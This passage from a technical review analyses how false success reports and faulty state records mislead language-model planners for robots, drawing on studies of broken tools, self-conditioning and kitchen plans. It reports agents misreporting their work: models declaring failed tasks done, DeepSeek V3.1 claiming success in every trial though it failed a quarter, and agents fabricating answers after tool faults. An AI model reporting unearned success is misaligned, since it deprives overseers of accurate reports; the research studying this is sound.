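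The detector may also check for the wrong thing. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots and other machines, cites an analysis of failed runs by a system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of them, the test for success contradicted the instruction or added a condition that the instruction didn't mention. Retrying doesn't help the robot pass such a test unless it meets the extra condition by accident.

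### Steps that depend on each other

If the robot misses the can and the detector accepts the grasp, the later skill "put the can in the bin" cannot succeed. This dependence between the steps does not lower qⁿ, which already accounts for the failure, but it does add wasted attempts. The robot retries the impossible step until the detector accepts it, which takes 2.8 attempts on average with the lenient detector and ten with the strict one.

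However, those rejected attempts are useful evidence. If a skill that usually works fails five times in a row, that suggests an earlier step went wrong. A planner that only repeats the skill ignores this evidence, but LLM-State's planner worked out that a microwave door would not open because the robot's gripper was holding food. So dependence between steps can raise r, provided the planner considers earlier steps when a later one fails. This works best when the dependent step comes soon after the earlier one. The robot tries to empty its gripper within two steps of picking up the can, but a missing screw in a piece of furniture may have no effect until someone sits on it.

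Sometimes a robot can correct its record of a task but can't undo the mistake. If it has poured water beside the glass, a later camera image can correct the record, but the water is still on the floor. The value e/(e + r) describes the record, and it applies to the task only where the robot can still do the missing step. On the errand, the robot can go back for the can. But if it has thrown away the wrong can and someone has emptied the bin, an accurate record lets it do little more than report the mistake.

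### The comparison with imitation learning

Errors are known to add up in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's own actions lead it into situations the recordings do not cover, and that the bound on its losses grows with the square of the task's length. In the notation of *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), a learner that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε loses at most on the order of εH² over H steps.

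*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal reason why the expected loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner makes its first mistake at step t of an H-step task and never recovers. It loses H − t + 1 steps, including step t. A longer task gives more chances for a first mistake and leaves more steps to lose after it. If the chance of a mistake at each step, ε, is 1%, the expected loss is 0.53 steps in a ten-step task and 1.97 steps in a twenty-step task, nearly four times as much.

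A false entry that nobody finds has a similar effect. With the lenient detector and no correction, an average of 3.9 steps end with a wrong record in a ten-step task, and 11.5 in a twenty-step task. Doubling the task length therefore roughly triples the number of wrong steps. At a much lower error rate the number would nearly quadruple, but at 9% most long runs go wrong early, which leaves fewer correct steps for additional errors to affect.

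The comparison no longer holds once errors can be corrected. With r at 0.3, the average loss is 2.0 steps out of ten and 4.3 out of twenty, so it grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, but its proof uses tasks designed so that a learner cannot recover from a mistake. Mistakes in a kitchen are usually easier to recover from.

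The causes also differ. The imitation learner errs because it is in an unfamiliar situation. A planner with a false record may be in a familiar situation and choose the right skill for the state the record describes. More training on expert decisions would not help, because the planner lacks information about the can. Language models can also make new errors because of earlier ones in their text, which is closer to what Ross and Bagnell describe. Finally, the quadratic bound applies to the total loss over all steps, while qⁿ is the chance of a run without errors. The chance of at least one error never grows faster than in proportion to the number of steps, so Ross and Bagnell's result gives no reason to expect a robot's failure rate to quadruple when its task doubles in length.

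### An experiment with deliberate detector errors

Most robot experiments vary how often skills fail without changing the detector. For example, when people interfered with the robot in Inner Monologue's kitchen experiments, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks and none of the tasks that combined driving and handling. The version with success detection completed 44% of the drawer tasks and 25% of the combined tasks. Such tests lower p but give little information about a or b.

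In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) varied a success detector's errors and measured the effect on task success. They used a simulation of ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot. The planner, a vision-language model, gave one command at a time to a vision-language-action model, and the detector determined when the command was complete and the planner should choose again. To make the detector as accurate as possible, the researchers gave it information from the simulator about which objects were touching. They then added random errors at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and tested false success and false failure reports separately.

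At an error rate of 10%, the success rate rose slightly with either false success or false failure reports. At higher error rates, false success reports reduced it drastically, while false failure reports had only a moderate effect. Hu and colleagues think false success reports did more damage because they make the planner move on to a new command too early. Their controlled test supports Huang and colleagues, who described false success reports as the more harmful kind in 2022.

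Part of the difference comes from the design, though, because the detector checks repeatedly while a command is running. If it checks five times before the robot has finished, a false success rate of 10% per check cuts the command short 41% of the time, and a 30% rate does so 83% of the time. A false failure rate of 50% delays the planner by only one extra check on average. Hu and colleagues note that their errors were independent from one check to the next, whereas a real detector that misses a success may keep missing it. They expect that to hurt considerably, because in another of their experiments, leaving the robot too long on one command caused tasks to exceed the two-minute limit.

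Cutting so many commands short does no harm at 10%, probably because the planner receives a new image and scene description every time it chooses, so it can detect that the banana is still on the table and repeat the command. In terms of the second model, r is high. The written history seems to have mattered very little. On the longer tasks, the robot succeeded about 60% of the time when the planner had only the last step in its memory and 59% when it had the whole episode. Hu and colleagues relate this to everything on the table being in view. On the errand, the can ends up in a closed bin and the robot leaves the counter, so a false report would be harder to notice.

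The accurate detector's advantage was also modest. Compared with a timer that returned control to the planner every eight seconds, it raised success from 73% to 81% on tasks with indirect instructions, such as putting "the sourest fruit" in a bowl. On the longer tasks, it raised success from 52% to 57%, but another table gives 58% for what should be the same timer configuration, so that gain is uncertain. On tasks with a single object, the timer was about as good as the detector.

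These longer tasks involved only two or three objects, and the experiment does not show how the damage from a given error rate grows with the number of steps. Hu and colleagues also ran their system on a physical ALOHA robot, where it put 12 of 15 fruits on the right plates, compared with 9 for a simpler version that also had a planner. They changed several components at once in that trial and did not vary the detector's errors. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies those errors on a physical robot, so the ten-step percentages are still only calculations.

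## What language models do with a wrong entry in the record

The ten-step calculations assume a planner that accepts every success report and makes no mistakes of its own. A language model is less predictable and may accept a false entry, such as "pick up the can: success" after a missed grasp. It may also ignore a true one, for example by ordering the robot to pick up a sponge that is missing from an accurate object list. Finally, it may make new errors because its text already contains old ones.

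A Bayes filter weighs a success report by the detector's error rates. A language model that accepts the report outright acts as if the false success rate were zero. A model that ignores it acts as if the report were equally likely in every state, so the correction step would change nothing. The filter does carry old mistakes forward, because each update starts from the previous belief, but it still calculates the next update correctly even when that belief is wrong.

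### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models accept false information from a tool, meaning a program whose output the model uses. Object detectors and robot skills both count as tools. A silent error is a wrong result that a tool returns without an error message, such as a false report of success.

In one experiment, five models received 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's output. When the calculator was "broken", all of its outputs were wrong. For example, it might give 21, 205 or −25 when the correct answer was 25. The table shows the share of problems each model answered correctly. For the last column, the models also received a warning that the tool can be wrong and a request to verify its output.

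| Model | Best score without a calculator | Working calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 99% | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 98% | 76% | 82% |
| Command-R | 63% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 94% | 57% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 98% | 84% | 90% |

In *Tools Fail*, GPT-3.5's score with a broken calculator was 63 points below its best score without one, although the paper's main text gives the largest loss as 47 points. This comparison exaggerates the calculator's effect, because the best scores came from more helpful prompts. When both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the broken calculator lowered GPT-3.5's score from 80% to 46%, but GPT-4's only from 89% to 86%. With five worked examples added, GPT-3.5 scored 87% with the broken calculator, slightly more than it did without one. Command-R still fell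 from 63% to 11%.

Accepting the calculator's answer is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a model's own working is right 90% of the time and the calculator is right 98% of the time, with independent errors. If they disagree and one of them is right, there is an 84% chance that it is the calculator. If the calculator is right only half the time, the chance falls to 10%. A Bayes filter would need the calculator's error rate to choose between the two answers. The basic prompt contained no information about that rate, and the warning added some.

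A warning can also make a model reject correct results, which would not show up in a test where the calculator is always wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore added 300 correct outputs and asked the models only to accept or reject each one. The warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79% to 86% and GPT-4's from 92% to 95%, but the smaller models now made most of their errors by rejecting correct outputs. A stricter success detector has the same trade-off.

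In another version, the models received the warning and a confidence score for each output. The researchers calculated the score from how closely the output matched the true answer, which a real calculator could not do. When the models answered directly, adding the score did not raise average accuracy. When they reasoned step by step first, average accuracy was 87% with the score and 81% with the warning alone. A detector's confidence could therefore be worth adding to the state record, but a planner might gain less from a real detector's score because it would be less informative than this one.

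The models caught errors more often in problems they could solve themselves. They also rejected an output more often if more of its characters were wrong, while the numerical size of the error mattered less. Errors are harder for a robot's planner to catch. A model can recalculate 9 × (20 + 7) from the question, but it can't tell from the words "pick up the can: success" whether the gripper closed on the can. If it reads only text, it can only check whether the entry is consistent with the others.

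### A tomato labelled as an apple

Sun and colleagues illustrate the same problem in ALFRED, a set of household tasks for a simulated robot. An object detector labels a tomato as an apple, and the component that chooses the next movement acts on the wrong label. If the instruction is to put an apple in the sink and the record lists an apple on the counter, nothing in the record would lead the planner to check the label.

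The tomato is only an illustration, but the researchers tested two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on errors from the same kind of system. Each model received the camera image, the state of the task and the output of one tool, and had to accept or reject the output. The test covered 214 object lists and 490 suggested actions.

The models' F1 scores combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. On the object lists, GPT-4o scored 69 at best and Gemini 67. On the suggested actions, they scored 43 and 49 with a plain prompt, and 60 and 65 with step-by-step reasoning and a checklist of common failures, such as being too far from the object. None of these scores is impressive, since a program that always gave the same answer could score 67 if that answer were right half the time.

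The models in ALFRED were supposed to reject an object list only if it contained a mistake that mattered for the task, but they also rejected many acceptable lists. Their accuracy was extremely low on lists with no mistakes. The calculator results therefore do not show that models generally accept what a tool returns. The ALFRED models also had the camera image, which a text-only planner lacks.

### Silent errors in tests from 2026

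All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran a similar test on six newer ones, the standard and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. A reasoning version works through a problem in writing before it answers. The models carried out 24 tasks with software tools, such as managing files or booking travel. Kraishan introduced one fault in each faulty run. Three of the four types of fault produced an error message. In the fourth, the tool returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

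The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent error. They also did so in 26.8% of trials without a fault, partly because the software sometimes produced errors of its own. If reactions unrelated to the silent error were equally common in the silent-error trials, the models caught only about 44% of the wrong values. Another language model classified the reactions and agreed with a human in 86% of the cases both judged.

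Two results differ from what the calculator experiment might suggest. Asking the model in the prompt to check each result made no difference, although Kraishan tested this only on the two versions of Claude. The reasoning versions reacted to faults 9.3 points less often than the standard ones, though they changed their plans more often.

Silent errors did not clearly reduce the share of tasks that ended in the right state, but this result probably does not apply to robots. In these trials, the tool had worked correctly and only the value it returned was wrong. After a missed grasp, the can is still on the counter, so the task remains incomplete even if the planner's later choices are sensible.

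Two other text-based studies suggest that the problem persists. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that after a silent failure, seven open models answered wrongly 74.0% of the time and three frontier models 70.2% of the time. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended with the model confidently giving an answer it had never obtained, and traced this to the model not questioning the faulty data when it first received it.

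In the first of these studies, models that had been warned still tended to give a number. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the share of wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. Allowing that answer had no effect without evidence of a fault. This suggests that a robot's planner needs both a reason to doubt an entry and an acceptable way to express that doubt, such as marking the can's location as unknown.

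### When the planner ignores a true report

Huang and colleagues observed the opposite error in Inner Monologue. The planner sometimes ignored feedback and chose skills involving objects that were not in the scene. They do not say how often this happened or in which of their three settings. Their planners were PaLM and a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters, so the observation is weak evidence about current models.

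The instruction may be one cause, because it makes some continuations very likely. If a person asks for a sponge, "pick up the sponge" is a natural next line even when the object list contains only a cup. Only the kitchen version had a value function that could rule out such a skill.

Whether the planner should disregard a list depends on how reliable the list is. Suppose the sponge is by the sink with a probability of 0.8, and the list doesn't mention it. If the list comes from ViLD, which found 72% of the objects in view, and we assume for simplicity that it never invents a sponge, the filter gives

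0.8 × 0.28 / (0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2) = 0.53

Looking for the sponge by the sink would still be reasonable. But if a person who misses one object in a hundred wrote the list, the probability that the sponge is there falls to 0.04. People wrote the lists in Inner Monologue's kitchen, so it is hard to justify the planner ignoring them.

*HEAL* (2025) examines such errors more systematically. It adds objects to the instruction that are not in the scene, removes objects that the task requires, replaces object names with synonyms, or makes the scene contradict the task, so that the plans for the original and altered versions can be compared. *EmbodiedEval* (2025) also lists errors involving absent objects as common in models that control simulated agents, along with repeated attempts to pick things up and trouble adapting after a failure. Those models worked from images, so some may have misread the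 scene rather than ignored a correct description.

### A puzzle that a robot solved faster from images

If a model sometimes misuses true information, better information may not improve its decisions. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) investigated this with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The model has to discover these dependencies by trying parts one at a time. The robot solves the puzzle when it moves one particular part, and it has 20 attempts.

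The model was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and a real robot arm carried out its choices. Before each choice, o1 received a colour image, a colour image with depth information, or a text giving the true position of every part. Zenkri and Brock ran ten trials with each type of input. The model solved the puzzle in eight of the ten trials with each type, but it reached eight solved trials after 11 steps with colour images and after 15 with the true positions.

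o1 misread the result of its last action in an average of 21.7% of steps with colour images, 26.8% with depth information and 4.9% with the true positions. The last figure comes from six errors in four of the trials. Zenkri and Brock think o1 most likely invented changes that contradicted the text it had received. Statler's writer made similar errors, inventing conditions for blocks that nobody had described.

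They attribute the faster solutions to misreadings breaking up o1's repetitive behaviour. If a part doesn't move, an accurate report leaves the text almost unchanged, and the model may repeat the same sequence. A false report gives it something new to respond to. They tested this with GPT-4o in a simulation without images. At each step, the simulation reversed the reported outcome of the last action with a fixed probability.

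GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials (about 7 of 30) when the reports were accurate, and about 2.85 times as often (about 20 of 30) when 40% of the reports were false. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so false reports can help a model solve this puzzle. Performance declined again at higher error rates.

The evidence that fewer loops caused the improvement is weaker. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions appeared twice in one trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when all reports were accurate, and this share was about 26% lower when 40% of reports were false. But failed trials last for all 20 steps, which leaves more room for repetition. By a rough calculation, an agent that chose among the four parts at random would repeat some three-action sequence in about three-quarters of 20-step trials, but in fewer than one in five ten-step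 trials. Some loops may therefore be a result of a trial's length rather than its cause. Comparing only the first ten steps of every trial would help to distinguish these explanations.

The explanation also fits the robot results only partly. Images with depth information produced more misreadings than plain colour images. At these rates, the simulation would predict better performance with the depth images, but o1 was slower with them. Colour images may have helped because they showed how the parts were arranged, and the simulation can't rule this out because it used no images. The robot result is also uncertain, because the 11 and 15 steps are when the eighth of ten trials succeeded in each case, and one slow trial could change either number.

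Accurate information would not harm a planner that used it well, because the planner could always ignore part of it. A hand-written strategy based on human behaviour, given the true positions, solved the puzzle every time and in fewer steps than o1. The problem is therefore how the models chose their actions. The puzzle rewards trying something different, so the result does not mean that false reports would help on the can-and-sponge errand, where a false report of success makes the robot skip a necessary step.

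### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests whether a model becomes less accurate after reading its own mistakes. Each model had a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. This is a simple form of state estimation, in which the total is the state and each word changes it in a known way.

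Most of the models were nearly always right on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that answered without written reasoning, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained more errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they set the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

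Both the length of the history and the errors in it reduced accuracy. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But even these large models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a series of errors with another error.

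The measure counts an update as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Self-conditioning therefore makes the update itself less reliable, in addition to carrying the old error forward as a Bayes filter would. In the second model of the previous section, the error rate e would rise after each mistake, so the chance of a wrong record would grow faster than the table there shows.

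Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, and they may have recalculated the total from the words, which were all still in the text. A robot's planner can use the same method to correct its own reasoning, as LLM-State does, but not to correct a false success report.

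Asking the models to check their earlier totals worked less well than removing old turns. Checking helped the Gemma models at first, but it used up the available text length, and accuracy then fell sharply. Removing old turns worked better because the next total depends only on the latest total and the new word. In a robot's log, however, an old line about an empty drawer may still matter many steps later.

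Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs that other researchers had annotated to see whether self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic tasks. They estimate that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a text-based game set in simulated households, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33% for online shopping and 20% for general research questions. These estimates are rough because the researchers looked for runs in which the model kept repeating earlier mistakes, and a model may do that for other reasons, such as having no better plan.

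### When there is too much to keep track of

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) examined how errors in a written state depend on how much the model has to track. Their system resembles Statler. One call to a language model reads the state and chooses an action, and another updates the state from the new observation. A third call comments on the action but can't change anything. The model worked in three text simulators, where it moved objects between containers, found a way through locked rooms or combined software tools. Because the simulators recorded the true state, the researchers could check the model's version at every step.

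The tests varied the number of things to track from 5 to 40 and the number of conditions each action depended on, with 100 trials for each combination. On the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. A finer search placed the drop at about 14. The observations in these tests were accurate, so the model's errors in tracking the state did not come from a faulty detector.

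The written state usually went wrong before the actions did. Song and Cai checked whether, in failed trials near the drop, the written state fell below 50% correct (averaged over a few steps) before the model first chose an impossible action. It did in 71 to 78% of these trials, depending on the task and model, and the impossible action came first in at most 3%. The typical gap was two steps. This order makes sense, because the planner chooses actions from the written state and some wrong entries don't matter until an action depends on them. A program with access to the true state could therefore often have raised an alarm before the first impossible action, but a robot has only further observations, which may also be wrong.

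The researchers compare the sudden drop to water reaching its boiling point and argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a smoother decline. But a gradual build-up can also produce a drop that looks sudden. If the chance of a fatal error at each step rose from 0.1% with 5 things to track to 10% with 20, the chance of completing 40 steps would fall from 96% to 1.5%. The researchers also chose the object-moving task for their main tests partly because success had dropped sharply in a trial run.

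The paper says that stronger models reach the drop later, but its figures do not clearly support this. The drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for the larger GPT-4o, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama 3 70B. The order may depend on how well each model handled this format. The figures support keeping only the facts that matter for the task in the state record, but they are not limits on what a kitchen robot can track.

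### Applying these results to robots

Of these findings, only Huang and colleagues' remark about ignored feedback and the 30 lockbox trials come from physical robots, and the remark includes no rate. ALFRED uses a simulated robot. The broken calculator, the tests with software tools, the running totals and the three simulators used by Song and Cai involved only text.

The text results are most relevant to robots whose planners do the same job. Updating a written state from accurate text is the same kind of work in a simulator and in a kitchen, so the errors that Song and Cai measured could occur even in a robot with perfect sensors. Self-conditioning is a plausible risk for planners that reread their own summaries or thoughts. It is less clear whether false success reports would cause it, because they come from a detector, and Sinha and colleagues changed only what appeared to be the model's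 own answers.

The rates at which models accept silent errors are harder to transfer because they depend on how implausible the wrong value is and what the model can compare it with. A false "pick up the can: success" looks the same as a true one, so a text-only planner would probably miss it more often than the models in Kraishan's tests missed a wrong number. A planner that also receives a camera image is more likely to catch the error, provided the image shows the gripper and the model uses the image.

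Researchers could measure this without running a robot by taking logs from real tasks, changing a known share of the failure reports to success reports, and asking current models to choose the next skill, with and without the camera image. None of the studies described here included this test.

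## How a wrong state moves the plan away from the task

Once a planner accepts a false entry in the state record, each later choice can be consistent with that record and still take the robot further from what the person wanted. Plan drift is the growing difference between the actions the planner chooses and those the original instruction requires, whatever the cause.

### Plan drift and a change of goal

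*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away, over time, from the goal in its instructions. An agent here is a language model that chooses a series of actions, as a robot's planner does. A planner with a false record is still trying to throw the can away, whereas a planner with goal drift might start wiping the counter instead, even if its record correctly places the can there.

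A false state record can produce the same actions as a wrong goal or faulty reasoning, so a video of the robot would not always distinguish them. An engineer could stop the run, correct the record, and ask the planner to choose again with the same instruction. If the planner returns to the task, the false record caused the drift. Otherwise, the cause is its goal or its reasoning.

A planner's input can also change its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) told agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to this goal well under pressure, but often abandoned it after reading a history in which a weaker agent had drifted from it. Such a history can be entirely accurate, so correcting its facts would not return the agent to its original goal.

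### A missed can, line by line

The following run is invented. Its record uses the format of Inner Monologue's kitchen version, where a line without a failure mark counts as a success. A person asks the robot to throw away the can on the counter. The gripper closes beside the can, and the success detector misses the failure. The last two columns count the skills that remain before the planner can correctly declare the task done.

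| Line in the record | What happened | Skills left according to the record | Skills really left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. find a can | The robot stops in front of the can | 3 | 3 |
| 2. pick up the can | The gripper closes on nothing | 2 | 3 |
| 3. go to the trash | The robot drives off without the can | 1 | 4 |
| 4. put down the can | The gripper opens over the bin and nothing falls out | 0 | 4 |
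| 5. done | The robot stops | 0 | 4 |

Except for a repeated pick, these steps match a worked example in the prompt, in which the robot throws away a coffee cup. Each line would be right if the lines above it were true. The plan first departs from the task at line 3, where the robot should have tried again to pick up the can. After the drive, the robot would also have to return to the counter to correct the error, and after "done" it can no longer correct it.

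Whether an accurate observation would have exposed the error depends on when it arrived:

| After line | Accurate success report | Accurate object list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Exposes the missed grasp | Contains the can either way |
| 3 | Reports a successful drive | Exposes the empty gripper, because no can is in view |
| 4 | Exposes the failed put-down | Contains no can either way, if the bin hides its contents |
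| 5 | None, because no skill has run | Exposes the error only if the robot looks at the counter |

The object list is therefore most useful at line 3, when the can should be in the gripper and nowhere else. But in the prompt that Huang and colleagues printed, object lists appear only after the robot picks something up or puts it down, not after it drives. If their software kept to this pattern, the planner would have received no list at line 3.

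How well an object list corrects a wrong state depends on how often its source misses objects. In an earlier example, a success report raised the probability of a good grasp to 0.91. Suppose the list at the bin then contains no can. ViLD missed 28% of objects, so if it never lists an object that isn't there, the probability that the can is in the gripper falls only to 0.74. Under the same assumption, it would fall to 0.09 if the list came from a person who misses 1% of objects.

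A failure report at line 4 would come late, and the planner might respond to it badly. In the prompt's examples, every failure mark is followed by another attempt at the same skill. If the planner followed that pattern, it would open the empty gripper over the bin a second time.

### Missing preconditions and early stops

A false entry can have four results. The robot may use a skill when a precondition (a fact that must hold for the skill to work) is not met, stop before the task is done, substitute a different object or goal, or change the world in a way that is hard to undo. The run with the can includes the first two.

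If the software checks a command's preconditions, a failed check can reveal the error. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot whose "place" command fails when the robot is holding nothing and returns an error message giving the reason. At line 4, that error message would have sent the planner back to the can.

The models still reported successes that had not happened. After putting three objects in a cupboard, the robot had to swap two of them. DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 trials but reported success in all 306, so about 75 reports were false. The model was heavily compressed, which may have made it perform worse. Some models refused to start the swap because they judged it already finished. The system also saved each report, labeled with the model's own verdict, in a memory for later tasks, so a false report of success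 could remain there after the run.

Current models differ in how they end a failed run. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs and declared the task done in 24%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declared it done in 45%. Claude Opus 5.5 also declared failed tasks done more often than Astra. Giving up leaves the task unfinished too, but the person knows that it is unfinished. These are shares of failed runs, so they do not show which model makes false claims most often overall.

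A false "done" can also stop a planner from using its remaining time. *RobotWorld* (2026) describes a run in which Kimi K3 declared a block-sweeping task complete at step 861 of 1,000. The simulation continued because the task was unfinished, and the model issued 69 commands that only changed the height of its empty arm. In another run, a DeepSeek model commanded the robot's base to stay still for the last 105 steps. These are single cases, but in both the planner still controlled the robot and made no further attempt at the task.

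The opposite error is to carry on after the task is finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored the state of a simulated house separately from the model's final report. The models saw only camera images and received no success reports. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both reached the goal in about 40% of 1,000 episodes, but Doubao reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL often used up its steps without reporting anything. On the errand, a planner with this problem might go looking for a can that is already in the bin.

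### A lighter block and somebody else's drink

Huang and colleagues present choosing a substitute as one of Inner Monologue's strengths. In their example, a robot was told to put any two blocks in a purple bowl. It failed to lift a purple block that the researchers had deliberately made too heavy. After the hint "the purple block is too heavy", the planner proposed to "find a lighter block", and the robot completed the task.

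If the hint had been false and the gripper had merely slipped, the substitution would still have been harmless as long as two other blocks were available, because any two would do. But if the person had asked for the purple block, the same response would have put the wrong block in the bowl, and the success detector would have correctly reported that the robot had moved it. The robot would then have had no reason to touch the purple block again, so the substitution would have removed the steps that might have exposed the false hint.

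The examples in the kitchen prompt also show the planner substituting one object for another, mostly where the instruction leaves a choice. For example, when the person wants a fruit and the orange is missing from the object list, the robot picks up an apple. In a riskier example, a person says they have finished their drink and asks the robot to throw it away. The planner tries a Sprite, receives a list that contains only a Coke, and throws away the Coke.

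That works if the list is complete, as it usually was when people wrote the lists. If the person's drink was a Sprite that ViLD had missed, the robot would throw away someone else's Coke. The record would correctly show that the pick and the put-down had both succeeded.

### When every report is true

In Inner Monologue's simulated tabletop tasks, the record includes the goal. At the start of a task, the language model turns the instruction into a list of sub-goals. An instruction to move a cyan, a yellow and a brown block to the top left corner should produce three sub-goals. After each action, a script reports which sub-goals are complete, checking only this list and not the instruction.

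If the model omits the brown block, the robot moves the other two, the script reports both sub-goals as complete, and the planner stops. Both reports are true, but the brown block has not moved. A better camera would not help, because the script already has perfect information about the blocks. The planner could detect the omission only by comparing its list with the instruction and the objects named at the start, both of which are still in the text.

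Leaving out a block is a state error, because the state includes which parts of the instruction remain undone. The model mistranslated the instruction once, at the start, rather than moving away from it over time, so this is not quite goal drift.

Huang and colleagues do not report how often the lists were wrong, but their success rates count such errors as failures, because a separate program judged each task from the true positions. With the lists, the robot completed 86% of runs when the task was to put blocks on bowls of a different colour, but only 6% when it was to stack all the blocks in a given place. Wrong lists may have contributed to the low figure, but the researchers also added noise to the robot's movements, which makes a tower hard to build.

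A model can also write a goal that no action can satisfy. In an example from *HEAL*, a model had to turn an instruction to arrange chairs into goals that a program could check. It wrote that each chair should be "ARRANGED", but the simulator allowed only the states clean, free, grabbed and occupied. A planner that waited for the program to confirm this goal would never stop.

The goal can be too vague as well as too short. In a simulated bathroom, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested models on cleaning a bar of soap and putting it in the bath. A DeepSeek model put the soap in the object named "Bathtub", but the task required the "BathtubBasin" inside it, so the model met one of three goal conditions. Gemini 3.8 first put the soap in the "Bathtub" too, then moved it and met all three.

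Reports about the robot's own movements have a similar limit. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs for a simulated two-armed robot and used a hidden program to judge the results. Some tasks failed even though the robot had completed the movements it was told to make. A report that the arm reached the bin can be true even if the arm isn't holding the can it was supposed to put there.

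### SIMMER and errors that surface late

An action can also succeed but have an unreported side effect. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied such cases in a text-only kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Six language models each wrote complete plans for 100 recipes, which took 26.6 actions on average. A program then simulated each plan and tracked the true state, including contamination.

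The program distinguishes two kinds of failure. An immediate failure violates a precondition, for example when the plan has the robot slice a lemon before picking up a knife. A latent failure violates no precondition, so the plan continues. In the main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. The program tracks the contamination from object to object and counts a failure if the robot serves the contaminated food uncooked.

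Some latent failures are irreversible, meaning no later action can repair them. The robot can add forgotten salt to a soup, but it can't remove the bacteria from the salad. The table gives the number of plans out of 100 with each kind of failure, and one plan can have several kinds.

| Model | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 20 | 17 |
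| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 45 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 34 | 1 |

Lu and colleagues write that most latent failures had irreversible consequences. That fits five of the models, but fewer than half of GPT-5.4's plans with a latent failure contained an irreversible one. The rates also depend on the program's rules. For example, eggs start out dirty, and a plan fails if it doesn't include washing them. The experiment involved no robot or camera, so it measures errors in planning, not perception.

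Feedback like Inner Monologue's did not solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 wrote the whole plan in advance, it averaged 1.75 immediate and 1.11 latent failures per plan. When an Inner Monologue version gave it an updated state after every step, immediate failures fell to 0.28, but latent failures rose to 1.91. The share of plans without any failure rose only from 13% to 15%. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback contains no sign of a latent failure, and that the extra actions in a revised plan create more opportunities for one. In the run with the can, the same feedback would reveal the empty gripper at line 4 but not the dirty board.

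Asking GPT-5.4 to keep track of the state while it planned reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed about the same, at 1.13. This is probably because the prompt's questions about the state cover what the robot is holding, where objects are, which containers are open, and which appliances are on. Contamination comes up only in a separate question about hazards. Using the safety questions alone reduced latent failures to 0.55. A planner that tracks the state carefully can still contaminate food if its state record has no entry for contamination.

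The full set of questions reduced GPT-5.4's latent failures by 69%, to 0.34 per plan. But the model ran at low reasoning effort without the questions and at high effort with them, so the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain. DeepSeek V3.2, whose settings did not change, improved by 26%.

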